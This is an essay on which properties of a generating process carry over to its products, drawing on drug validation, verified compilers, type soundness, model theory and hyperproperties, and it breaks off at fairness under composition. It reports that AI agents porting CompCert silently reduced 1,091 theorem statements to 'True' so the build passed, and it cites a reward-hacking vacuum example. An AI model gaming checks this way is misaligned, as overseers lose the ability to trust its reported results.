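# Which properties of a generating process are inherited by everything it produces

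## What it means for a product to inherit a property from its process

A generating process is anything that produces many items by a repeatable procedure, such as a grammar, a compiler, a drug factory, natural selection or the training of neural networks. Each item it produces, such as a sentence, a vial or a trained network, is a product. People often know a good deal about a process and almost nothing about a particular product, so they infer the product's properties from the process. For example, they conclude that a vial is sterile because the factory sterilises its vials. This kind of inference can be as reliable as a mathematical proof or worthless, depending on the process and even more on the property.

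### When nobody can check every product

Manufacturers cannot test every unit of a sterile drug, because a sterility test uses up the unit. Testing a sample leaves some doubt about the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug-making, and its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) cites the national pharmacopeia for the point that no plan for sampling a sterilised load can show with complete assurance that the untested units are sterile. GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012) recounts how contaminated bottles of injectable fluid pushed regulators towards this view in the 1970s. The guideline, which FDA replaced in 2011, states that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product". Manufacturers therefore validate the process, which means documenting evidence that it will consistently produce products that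 meet their specification. They still test finished units as well, because FDA wanted both.

In software, the problem is how fast AI writes code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, as the share of proposed code changes that the company labelled AI-written rose from near zero to about 90%. The load on each human reviewer doubled, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Developers did not reverse changes any more often than before, so the study gives no sign that worse code got through, but it does show that people reviewed less carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly reports that human comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half from their early 2024 level, based on a sample of 54,000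 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter.

A process that keeps producing new kinds of thing is worse still. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast two ways of searching for a good design. In directed search, an engineer writes an objective and a computer adjusts a list of numbers to meet it. In open-ended search, the designer only sets up conditions and incentives under which novelty keeps appearing. Their example is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which self-copying programs competed for a shared computer memory. The experimenter wrote one self-copying program by hand, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

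Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether and how anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe. They see reason to doubt it, because the starting conditions are so far from the eventual products that small changes may have effects nobody can predict. They also see some reason for hope, because the search may have higher-level regularities that hold across runs. Their evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia wrecked ecosystems and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. One experiment they propose is to run a search for a while, split it into copies that differ only in their later random choices, and measure how far the copies diverge. They acknowledge that they can offer few confident recommendations.

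The question has since become more pressing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that researchers should deal with it before large-scale deployment, but concede that direct oversight of every product is often impractical. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that whatever mechanism made a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. People are already building precursors to such systems. *Habitats* (2026), for example, describes a system that generates executable objectives for AI agents. Its responsible-use statement lists unintended goals among the dangers and calls for sandboxing, a reliable way to halt and roll back, and human approval before any real-world deployment. Human approval is sensible, but it is another form of inspection, so it runs into the bottleneck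 that He and colleagues measured. This is why a fact about the process that would cover all the products at once is appealing.

### Two properties, not one

A transfer claim has the form "if the process has property Q, then its products have property P". Q and P are usually different properties, although the word "inherit" suggests that they are the same.

A compiler translates the source code people write into code a machine can run. Under the definition used in Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), a compiler is verified if it comes with a formal proof that any code it outputs preserves the meaning of the source. The appeal is that one proof about the compiler establishes that each program it outputs behaves as its source prescribes, so nobody has to prove this for each program separately.

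Leroy notes that a compiler that rejects every source program counts as verified. It has Q, and since it produces nothing, all of its products trivially have P. A transfer claim can therefore be true but useless. P can also be narrower than it sounds. A compiled program that faithfully follows its source has P even if the source is full of mistakes.

### Five strengths of transfer

Transfer claims differ in how much of the output they cover.

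- Every product. A padlock with four dials lets its owner set any code from 0000 to 9999. Every code that anyone ever sets on it has four digits, and nobody needs to see a code to know this. A claim of this strength is a universal guarantee.
- Most products. A fair shuffle deals a five-card hand without four of a kind more than 99.9% of the time. A claim that holds with at least a stated probability, over the randomness of the process itself, is a probabilistic guarantee. It gives no help in telling which hands are the exceptions.
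- Products on average. A fair die averages 3.5 over many rolls and never once shows 3.5.
- Only an ideal product. A pupil who could answer every possible question in arithmetic would understand arithmetic. The school passes pupils who got 70% on one paper, and some of them memorised the answers. The claim about the perfect pupil is true, and no actual pupil is covered by it.
- None. Printing presses are heavy and newspapers are light.

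One process can have properties at several of these strengths. Every roll of a die lies between one and six, most rolls are not a six, and the average is a number that no roll produces. So it makes little sense to ask whether a process passes on "its properties" without specifying the property P. The usual mistake is to draw a conclusion at a greater strength than the evidence supports. FDA defined validation as giving "a high degree of assurance", which is a claim about most vials, or very nearly all of them, but is easily misread as a claim about every vial.

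### Guarantees, forecasts and bounds

A forecast is somebody's prediction of what a process will probably produce. Like a probabilistic guarantee, it comes with a probability. The guarantee's probability comes from the known randomness of the process, as with the shuffled cards, whereas the forecast's depends on what the forecaster has seen and how good their model is.

Sheth and colleagues write the forecast out. A system produces a series of artifacts $A_1, A_2, \dots$, and an observer who has seen the first $t$ of them has a predictive model $M_t$. If $h(A)$ is the harm that an artifact does, the observer's estimate of the risk from a later artifact $A_{t'}$ is

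$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. The certificate fails when one future artifact falls below the threshold and a still later one rises above it. Sheth and colleagues also borrow a definition on which a system is open-ended only if, for an observer who stops learning at any given moment, there are always later artifacts that are harder to predict. (The other half of the definition is that an observer who keeps watching gets better.) Put together, these mean that nobody can forecast once and be done. Safety becomes a property of the whole future series, and someone has to keep assessing it.

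This is a good argument against relying on forecasts, but not against guarantees. A machine could print even numbers, each longer than the last, with all digits but the final one chosen at random. A fixed observer would find each number harder to predict than the one before, yet every number would be even. Unpredictable products can share a property if the process enforces it. Sheth and colleagues allow for this when they propose rules that a system should never violate, though they grant that no such list would capture every unsafe behaviour. A good part of the difficulty is that harmlessness is much harder to enforce than evenness.

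A bound limits how far some measured quantity can go. A speed limiter, for example, keeps a lorry to 90 kilometres an hour but doesn't control where it goes. Sheth and colleagues suggest "novelty budgets", which cap how much each artifact may differ from the one before. If the cap is $\delta$ on some measure of distance, then after $n$ steps the latest artifact lies at most $n\delta$ from the first. If the cap is 1 and the nearest dangerous artifact is 50 units from the first, no artifact within the first 49 steps can be dangerous, but the bound doesn't rule out a dangerous one from the fiftieth step on.

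A bound applies to every product, so in that respect it is as strong as a universal guarantee. But it limits only a number, and someone has to show separately that the number tracks what people care about. For example, counting the words that differ between two recipes doesn't show whether both are safe to eat, because changing one word can make a dinner recipe poisonous.

### How training produces a network

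Trained neural networks are the products that come up most often in arguments about AI safety, and a toy example is enough to explain the vocabulary. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its architecture is the fixed form of the formula, which engineers choose before training, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Modern networks have billions of weights. Here is one with two, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which turns an input $x$ into the output

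$$w_1 x + w_2.$$

Suppose the training data consist of one example, in which input 2 should give output 6. The training error measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, here $(2w_1 + w_2 - 6)^2$. Gradient descent is the update rule that repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces this error. If both weights start at 0, the output is 0, which falls short by 6. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves the weights to 1.2 and 0.6, and the output to 3. The second moves them to 1.8 and 0.9, and the output to 4.5. Every step halves the shortfall, so the weights approach 2.4 and 1.2, where the output is 6.

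Training normally starts from random weights, which the computer derives from a number called the random seed, so a different seed means a different starting point. If another seed starts the weights at 0 and 5, gradient descent converges to 0.4 and 5.2, which also give an output of exactly 6. Both networks have zero training error, but for the input 10, one outputs 25.2 and the other 9.2.

The two runs shared an architecture, a data set and an update rule, and some facts are true of both resulting networks. This architecture's outputs lie on a straight line whatever the weights, even before training. If training reaches zero error, the network is right on the training example. Neither fact determines the network's output at 10.

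A training procedure is the whole recipe (architecture, data, objective, update rule, order of stages), and a training run is one execution of it with one seed. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward instead of being shown the desired outputs, and the update makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This can reinforce behaviour nobody intended. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on narrower data. It changes the weights, so something that was true of the network before fine-tuning may be false afterwards.

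### What the argument has to establish

Anyone who argues that a product has property P because its process had property Q needs to show both that the process had Q and that Q in a process guarantees P in its products. Either claim can be true without the other.

The FDA guideline gives two examples of how a product can lack a property its maker expected from the process. In the first, a maker of heart valves received complaints that the valve supports were fracturing in use. The supports had met every specification for materials and dimensions, but those specifications did not ensure durability. Machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire frame, and the metal fatigued and broke. In the second, a tablet maker replaces one type of blender with another, assumes that the two perform alike, and keeps the old mixing times. If the blenders differ enough, the tablets may have very different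 strengths. The original validation was sound, but it applied to a process that the factory no longer ran. FDA asks manufacturers to record times, temperatures and equipment for routine production, and these records let someone check afterwards whether the factory followed the documented process.

Even a mathematical proof of correctness depends on assumptions that can be wrong. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) note that CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has still had bugs, some of which could have produced wrong code without warning. They look for places where errors could enter through the proof's assumptions, such as its model of the programming language and its connections to code outside the proof. A compiler can match its model exactly even if the model misdescribes the machine it runs on.

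*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed AI agents to move CompCert's verified core into Lean, a different proof checker, in about six weeks. Before the main work of rebuilding the proofs began, the first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" at once, and the software had built without errors. Without the audit, the port could have collected many accepted proofs that established nothing about compiled programs. The agents repaired the statements and went on to discharge all 4,908 recorded proof obligations. Wang and colleagues rely on source reviews and tests for the separate question of whether the Lean version matches the original CompCert. In one test, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs.

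## Proving that everything produced has a property

A compiler can output infinitely many programs, so no proof about them can go through them one at a time. It has to work from the rules that produce them. Suppose a process begins with some starting items and makes new items only by applying a fixed set of rules to items it already has. Call an item derivable if some finite sequence of rule applications leads to it. To show that every derivable item has a property P, it is enough to show that

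- every starting item has P, and
- every rule preserves P, meaning that if the items that go into the rule have P, so does the item that comes out.

To see why this is enough, suppose some derivable item lacked P. The steps leading to it would then include a first item without P. That item can't be a starting item, because those all have P, so a rule must have produced it from earlier items that all had P. This contradicts the check that every rule preserves P. Mathematicians call this argument induction over the rules, and they call a property that passes both checks an inductive invariant. A process with four rules needs five checks, one for each rule and one for the starting items, however many things it produces.

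### The MU puzzle

Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains a puzzle that is about the smallest interesting case. The player starts with the string MI and tries to reach MU, using only these rules:

| Rule | Example | Effect on the number of I's |
|---|---|---|
| Add U to the end of a string that ends in I | MI → MIU | none |
| Double everything after the M | MIU → MIUIU | doubles it |
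| Replace any III with U | MUIIIU → MUUU | subtracts 3 |
| Delete any UU | MUUU → MU | none |

A player might go from MI to MII, then MIIII, then MUI, and continue for some time without reaching MU. A computer that generated every derivable string in turn would never print MU, but it would never finish either, so even a billion strings without MU wouldn't prove that MU can't be derived.

Counting the I's shows that MU can't be derived from MI. MI has one I. One rule doubles the number of I's and another subtracts 3, and neither can turn a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is. The other two rules don't change the number of I's. So in every derivable string, the number of I's is not a multiple of 3. MU has zero I's, and zero is a multiple of 3.

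The argument depends on the starting item as well as the rules. All four rules also preserve the opposite property, "the number of I's is a multiple of 3", but the starting string MI doesn't have it. If the game started from MIII, the player could win in one move.

### Why a stronger claim can be easier to prove

Induction fails on "is not MU", the obvious property to try when the player only wants to know whether a string could be MU. The property is true of MI and every other derivable string, but the rules can turn a string that has it into one that doesn't. Replacing III with U turns MIII into MU, and deleting UU turns MUUU into MU.

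Neither MIII nor MUUU is derivable, but we can't use that fact in the induction. When we check a rule, we can assume only that the input string satisfies P, and "is not MU" is a weak assumption. The remedy is to strengthen P by replacing it with a property that implies P and that the rules do preserve. The stronger property is easier to prove here because each step can also assume more.

So an induction can fail even when P is true, because the proof may need a stronger property that nobody has found yet. Finding that property can take ingenuity, since the rules may not suggest it, just as nothing in Hofstadter's rules suggests looking for multiples of 3.

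The count of I's is an unusually good invariant because it exactly separates the strings that can be derived from those that can't. Any string that consists of an M followed by I's and U's is derivable if the number of I's is not a multiple of 3. Most invariants are less exact and also hold for some strings that can't be derived.

### Type soundness

Language designers use the same pattern to rule out errors in running programs. A type is a label, such as "number" or "boolean" (true or false), that a checker assigns to each part of a program before it runs. A type system is sound if no program that passes the checker produces a certain class of error when it runs.

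Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved that well-typed programs in a small language cannot, in the words of his slogan, "go wrong". He gave every expression a mathematical value, with a special value called "wrong" for run-time failures, such as an "if" whose condition is not a boolean. He defined types so that "wrong" has no type. Then he proved, by induction on how expressions are built from smaller ones, that the value of a well-typed expression always has the expression's type, so it can't be "wrong".

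Most students now learn a different proof, from Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*. They treat running a program as rewriting it one step at a time, much as the MU player rewrites strings. Harvard's *The Power of Syntax*, a course note on the paper, explains why this caught on. Earlier proofs leaned on mathematical models tuned to particular language features, and they were hard to extend. Wright and Felleisen's proof kept its structure when they added changeable memory and jumps. (Milner had already conceded that his own theorem would be harder to extend to a language with changeable memory.)

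The small language in *Types*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, is enough to illustrate the whole argument. Its programs use `true`, `false`, `0`, `succ` (add one), `pred` (subtract one, except that `pred 0` is 0), `iszero` and `if … then … else`. The finished results, called values, are `true`, `false` and the numbers `0`, `succ 0`, `succ (succ 0)` and so on. A program is stuck if it is not a value and no rule gives it a next step. For example, `succ true` is stuck because no rule covers adding one to a truth value.

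The typing rules are what one would expect. `0` is a number, and `succ` and `pred` turn numbers into numbers. `true` and `false` are booleans, and `iszero` turns a number into a boolean. An "if" needs a boolean condition and two branches of the same type, and the whole "if" then has that type too. So this program has type number:

`if iszero (pred (succ 0)) then succ 0 else 0`

It runs in three steps:

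1. `if iszero 0 then succ 0 else 0`, because `pred (succ 0)` is `0`
2. `if true then succ 0 else 0`, because `iszero 0` is `true`
3. `succ 0`, which is the number one

Every line has type number. Soundness says that nothing can go badly in any such run, and the proof splits it into two parts:

- Preservation: if a program has type T and takes a step, the result has type T.
- Progress: a well-typed program is either a value or can take a step.

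In a proof of type safety, the inductive invariant is "has type T". Preservation shows that each step of the run keeps this invariant true, and progress shows that a program satisfying it is not stuck, which is what the programmer cares about. *Well-typed programs can't be blamed* credits the computer scientist Robert Harper with the summary "safety is preservation plus progress".

We use types to prove that programs don't get stuck because "is not stuck", like "is not MU", is not preserved from one step to the next. The program `succ (if true then true else true)` is not stuck, since the "if" can take a step, but that step produces `succ true`, which is stuck. "Is well typed" is a stronger property that is preserved. The checker rejects this program at the outset because `succ` needs a number.

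The proof of preservation checks each rule in turn. For an "if" of type T, there are three cases. If the condition is `true`, the program becomes the "then" branch, which has type T because the typing rule requires it. If the condition is `false`, the program becomes the "else" branch, which has type T for the same reason. Otherwise the condition takes a step. By the induction hypothesis it is still a boolean afterwards, so the whole "if" still satisfies the typing rule. The other constructs are no harder.

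One careless typing rule can break soundness, which requires both progress and preservation, and Software Foundations sets several examples as exercises. Suppose a rule makes `0` a boolean as well as a number. Then `if 0 then true else false` is well typed but stuck, so progress fails, although preservation still holds. Suppose instead that the rule makes `pred 0` a boolean but not `0`. Then `pred 0` steps to `0`, which is not a boolean, so preservation fails, although progress still holds.

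The types also exclude some harmless programs. `if false then 0 else true` gives `true` without error, but the checker rejects it because its branches have different types. Software Foundations calls typing a conservative approximation that doesn't account for what happens when the program runs.

### What a well-typed program can still do

A well-typed program can still return a wrong answer, even if the type system is sound. Swapping the two branches of the worked example makes it return zero instead of one, but its type doesn't change and the same soundness proof still applies.

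It usually doesn't exclude endless loops either. In Milner's theory, a computation that never finishes has a special value, and that value has every type, so a program that loops forever satisfies his theorem trivially. *Safety and Soundness*, a chapter of the textbook PAPL, notes that some restricted languages come with a proof that every program terminates, but a general-purpose language can't, because its designers included general recursion so that people could write unbounded loops. Some more specialised type systems have stronger results. In *Modeling Reachability Types with Logical Relations*, Bao, Jia and Wei (2025) prove termination for types that track how parts of a program share memory. Earlier work on these types had used progress and preservation to prove soundness, and Bao and colleagues used a mathematical model of what the types mean to prove termination as well.

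Type checking also guarantees only the properties that the types express. If the type "number" covers both metres and feet, the checker will accept a program that adds one to the other. A well-typed program can still email its user's passwords to a stranger.

### Kernels that make all the theorems

Milner's type system was already in use when he published it. It was part of ML, the language people used to program Edinburgh LCF, a system for constructing mathematical proofs by computer. LCF's design uses types to put induction over rules into practice, and many later proof assistants have copied it.

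A theorem prover can define a type called "theorem" and let only a small body of code, the kernel, create values of that type. The kernel contains the axioms and one function for each rule of inference. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Given anything else, it returns an error. All code outside the kernel, including elaborate search procedures and whatever the user writes, can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. The type checker enforces this restriction.

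If the axioms are true and each kernel function preserves truth, then every value of type "theorem" is true, regardless of who wrote the search procedure or how well. A bug in that procedure can waste time or prove an unwanted theorem, but it can't produce a false one. The MU puzzle would work the same way if programmers had only the string MI and four functions, one per rule, for making strings of type "derivable". However clever or malicious the programmers were, their code could never produce an MU of that type.

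This takes much less work than inspecting each proof, because a person can study a small kernel once and then trust the proofs it accepts from any source, including machines. Someone still has to read the theorems to check that they state the intended property. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the CompCert theorems that AI agents had reduced to "True", because "True" is trivially provable. Someone also has to argue from outside the system that the axioms and rules are sound, because a sufficiently strong consistent system can't prove its own soundness.

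### CompCert and the search for compiler bugs

CompCert, the verified C compiler from the last section, applies the pattern to pairs of programs. It translates C into machine-level code through a series of intermediate languages. For each translation, the proof defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the translated one. For example, the variable `x` might hold 5 in one while a particular register holds 5 in the other. The proof then shows that the two programs start in matching states and that whenever one takes a step, the other can reach a matching state. "The states match" is the inductive invariant, and it implies that the two programs behave alike from the outside. Combining the results for each translation proves the same for the whole chain.

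The theorem covers only source programs that have a defined meaning. This is a bigger restriction in C than it sounds. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, any of which leaves a program without a defined meaning. They mention a case in Google's Native Client, software for running untrusted code safely, where a routine tidying of the source introduced an undefined operation. As a result, the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing.

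In their paper, they mainly test whether compilers are correct in practice. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. Each output is a single number summarising the program's variables at the end. If two compilers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. With three or more compilers, a majority vote usually identifies which one is wrong. The method would miss a mistake that every compiler made, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

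The comparison is fair only if every generated program has exactly one meaning, so Csmith must guarantee this. It builds a program piece by piece and keeps a new piece only if the program so far is still safe. However, closing a loop can make safe code inside it unsafe. Suppose a loop begins by writing to the memory that `p` points to, which is safe because `p` points to a variable. If Csmith then adds a line at the bottom of the loop that sets `p` to null, the write is safe the first time round but undefined the second time. Csmith therefore re-analyses the program whenever it closes a loop, and deletes code from the end until everything is safe again.

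Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. These included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of theirs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation off, so the usual advice to turn it off when you suspect the compiler does not always help.

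Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that made it produce wrong code without warning, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. In one, the compiler mishandled a comparison between −1 and a truth value. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could emit a number that didn't fit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, which runs next, would catch such numbers, and it did. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes, but the compiler produced no wrong code when it crashed.

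The researchers who tested CompCert with Csmith found no errors in its middle stages, where the optimisations happen, although they found such errors in all the other compilers. They spent about six years of processor time looking, and by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

The proof may not fully explain CompCert's results in Csmith's tests. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places to go wrong. Csmith also leaves out a good deal of C, including recursion and floating-point numbers, and random testing cannot show that CompCert has no bugs. I find the comparison within CompCert more convincing, because the same team wrote the verified and unverified parts, and the wrong code came from the unverified part.

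### Where the premises fail

The induction covers only what the rules produce, and most practical languages offer some way around their rules. OCaml, a descendant of ML, has a function called `Obj.magic` that gives a value any type the programmer likes. Rust has blocks marked `unsafe`, in which programmers may do things that the compiler can't check. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) calls the progress-and-preservation result "a rather weak theorem" for this reason. The theorem applies only to programs that are well typed throughout, so it doesn't cover any program that uses a library with even one unsafe block.

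An alternative is to define a type by how its members behave, whether or not the checker would accept the code behind them. Somebody then proves by hand that the unsafe block behaves as its type requires, and the general theorem covers the rest of the program. Krebbers (2026), in *Mechanized verification of type systems using Iris*, presents this as a practical way to get machine-checked proofs for demanding type systems such as Rust's. This method restores the guarantee, but each piece of unsafe code needs a separate proof.

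Some type systems are unsound on purpose. *Are unsound type systems wrong?* (2018) gives the example of TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript. The essay raises little objection to deliberate unsoundness but more to false claims of soundness, because programmers who believe them will rely on assurances they don't have. It also points out that the traditional soundness theorem assumes a closed world, in which the same checker has examined all the code. That assumption fails when a typed program calls an untyped library.

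A more alarming case is a type system that is widely believed to be sound but isn't. Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, give a short Java program that the type checker accepts even though it treats a whole number as a piece of text. Java lets a programmer define a type `Constrain<A, B>` that makes sense only if every B is also an A. The checker therefore treats an object of this type as evidence that every B is an A. The program declares a variable whose value would be evidence that every whole number is a piece of text. No such object can exist, but Java also has `null`, which stands for a missing object and counts as a member of every object type. The program assigns `null` to the variable, and the checker accepts it as the evidence.

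This had been possible since 2004, when Java acquired the feature and Scala first appeared. Somebody noticed the problem in Scala in 2008, but the fix was put off and nobody saw the wider significance. Meanwhile, researchers had formalised Java many times. Amin and Tate argue that they missed the problem because researchers usually prove soundness for a minimal language that contains little beyond the feature they are studying. Those proofs could all be correct, because the problem came from how the other rules interacted with a further rule in the real language, roughly "`null` has every object type". This is the same kind of accident as deciding that `0` is a boolean, but in a language far too large for anyone to spot it at a glance.

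A proof can also rely on a wrong specification, since specifications are, as Yang and colleagues remark, complicated and error-prone themselves. The PowerPC gap is a mild example: CompCert's proof was valid for the processor its developers had described, but that processor accepted numbers that the real one could not. A proof checker can't detect this kind of mistake because it uses only the description. Csmith was able to find it by running the compiler's output through a real assembler.

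Even an accurate description of the processor leaves things out. Yang and colleagues note that proofs seldom cover "details" such as libraries and the code that reads and writes files. A faulty memory cell can also change a 0 to a 1 halfway through a run. The rules used in the proof don't include that change, so an invariant proved from those rules may not hold afterward.

Run-time checks give some protection here, but a soundness proof is a reason to remove them. Milner listed this as a benefit of his theorem, since compiled programs run faster when they don't have to keep track of types. Java still does some checks at run time. When Amin and Tate ran their program, the Java virtual machine, which executes compiled Java code, checked the value that was supposed to be text, found a whole number and stopped with an error.

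## Which properties survive combination, restriction and repetition

An inductive proof needs a property that every rule preserves, and finding one can take ingenuity. But for a few common operations, logicians have worked out exactly which properties survive, and sometimes the wording of a property is enough to tell whether it does.

### Passing from a whole to its parts

A group is a collection of elements with an associative operation, written here as multiplication, that combines any two elements into an element of the collection. It contains an identity, which leaves every element unchanged when multiplied by it, and each element has an inverse, which gives the identity when the two are multiplied. The positive real numbers form a group under ordinary multiplication. A subgroup is a group inside another group, with the same operation. For example, the powers of 2 (…, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, …)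 are a subgroup of the positive reals.

Multiplication of positive reals is commutative. Multiplication of the integer powers of 2 must be commutative too, because they are positive reals and their products are the same as before. Every positive real also has a positive real square root, but this subgroup doesn't inherit that property, since the square root of 2 is not an integer power of 2.

The difference shows up when we write the two properties in first-order logic, which builds sentences from "for every element" (∀), "there is an element" (∃) and connectives such as "and" and "not":

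- Commutativity: $\forall x\, \forall y\; (xy = yx)$
- Square roots: $\forall x\, \exists y\; (yy = x)$

A universal sentence starts with "for every" and never uses "there is". Removing elements can't make it false, because the remaining cases are unchanged. A sentence with "there is" can become false if the element that made it true is removed.

Under the Łoś–Tarski theorem, which Jerzy Łoś and Alfred Tarski proved in 1954–55, a first-order sentence that is true in a structure always remains true in its substructures if and only if it is equivalent to a universal sentence. (A structure is a collection with named operations and relations, and a substructure is a part of it that contains the result of every operation on its own elements.) *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (Sankaran, 2018) gives the example of a clique, a network in which every two points are linked.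 Deleting points from a clique leaves a clique.

The hard half of the proof starts from a sentence φ that passes to all substructures, and collects every universal sentence that follows from φ. The compactness theorem provides a structure satisfying a set of first-order sentences whenever every finite part of the set has one. If all the collected sentences are true in a structure A, the theorem gives a larger structure that contains a copy of A and satisfies φ. Since φ passes to substructures, A satisfies it too. The collected sentences are therefore together equivalent to φ, and by compactness finitely many of them are enough. Joining these with "and" gives a single universal sentence equivalent to φ.

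Which subsets count as substructures depends on which operations we name. If we name only multiplication, then 1, 2, 4, 8, … is a substructure of the positive reals, even though it doesn't contain the inverse of 2. If we also name inversion as an operation, every substructure must contain the inverses of its elements. "Every element has an inverse" then becomes the universal sentence "every element times its inverse is the identity", which every substructure inherits.

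A property can also survive some removals and not others. Suppose a town has a committee of at most five people such that everyone else knows a member. This stays true if anyone outside the committee leaves town. Sankaran generalises the Łoś–Tarski theorem to such cases. A sentence is equivalent to one that begins with $k$ uses of "there is" and then uses only "for every" exactly when, wherever it is true, there is a set of at most $k$ elements such that it stays true no matter which other elements are removed.

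The theorem fails for finite structures alone, where compactness isn't available. Universal sentences still pass to every part, but so do some sentences that have no universal equivalent among finite structures, so the lack of a universal form doesn't prove that parts fail to inherit a property. *Extension Preservation in the Finite and Prefix Classes of First Order Logic* (2020) proves a stronger failure for properties that pass from a structure to every larger one containing it. For any fixed number of alternations between "for every" and "there is", some sentence passes upwards among finite structures but has no equivalent there with at most that many alternations.

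### Three operations at once

Garrett Birkhoff's theorem of 1935 covers three operations together. The first is taking subgroups, or their counterparts in other kinds of algebra. Forming a product means pairing each element of one group with each element of another and multiplying the pairs part by part. Forming an image means merging elements in a way that respects the operation, as when we sort the whole numbers into even and odd. Birkhoff proved that a class of algebras survives all three exactly when equations define it. Commutativity is an equation, so it passes every time, but these other properties of groups each fail once:

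| Property | Subgroups | Products | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication is commutative | passes | passes | passes |
| Every element has a square root | can fail | passes | passes |
| There are at most ten elements | passes | can fail | passes |
| Only the identity squares to the identity | passes | passes | can fail |

The product of two ten-element groups has a hundred elements. For the last row, take the whole numbers under addition, where the identity is 0 and "squaring" a number means adding it to itself. Only 0 doubles to 0. But when the numbers are sorted into even and odd, even becomes the identity, and odd plus odd is even, so odd also squares to the identity.

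### Properties of one run and of all the runs

Programmers also restrict a process when they implement a specification. The specification usually leaves some choices open, and the implementation settles them. The usual requirement, called refinement, is that the implementation does only what the specification allows, so its possible runs are a subset of the specification's.

Refinement, which removes some of a system's possible runs, preserves every property that concerns single runs but may not preserve one that concerns the whole set. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a condition on a single run a trace property. A system has a trace property, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", if every run meets the condition, so removing runs can't break it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs, and many security policies are hyperproperties.

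Suppose a system holds a secret bit and outputs one bit, and its specification allows either output whatever the secret is. It has four possible runs:

| Secret | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The specification satisfies it, because 0 and 1 are both possible outputs whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret is a correct refinement, because it keeps only runs that the specification allows, but it violates the policy because its output reveals the secret.

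An implementation that must give exactly one output for each secret has four options: always output 0, always output 1, copy the secret, or flip it. All four are permitted refinements, but copying and flipping leak the secret completely. Checking runs one at a time against the specification cannot reveal the leak.

Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that are safe to refine as those closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs has the property, so does every subset. The policy about the secret bit isn't closed under subsets because if some run with secret 0 outputs 1, the policy requires a run with secret 1 that also outputs 1. An implementation can keep the first run and drop the second, just as the powers of 2 include 2 but not its square root.

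A stronger property, observational determinism, again solves the problem. It requires that any two runs that look alike to the public at the start continue to look alike. Because this applies to every pair of runs, every subset inherits it. The specification above would fail because it can start in the same way and output either bit, and its writers would have to specify the output themselves. However, observational determinism also excludes some harmless variation, such as a scheduler running tasks in an unpredictable order.

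Induction still works for many of these properties. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if at most $k$ runs are always enough to expose a violation, checking the hyperproperty reduces to checking an ordinary property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. To check for leaks, for example, one can run two copies with different secrets and prove by an inductive invariant that their public variables always agree.

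A property that is closed under subsets can still fail as runs accumulate. Suppose a system splits a password into five shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and the policy is that the system must never give out all five across all its runs. Removing runs can't break this policy, but five runs that each reveal a different share are acceptable individually and together reveal the password.

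### Combining parts that are sound on their own

Large systems combine components that different people have tested separately. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show that fair components can form an unfair system. They focus on individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task receive similar treatment.

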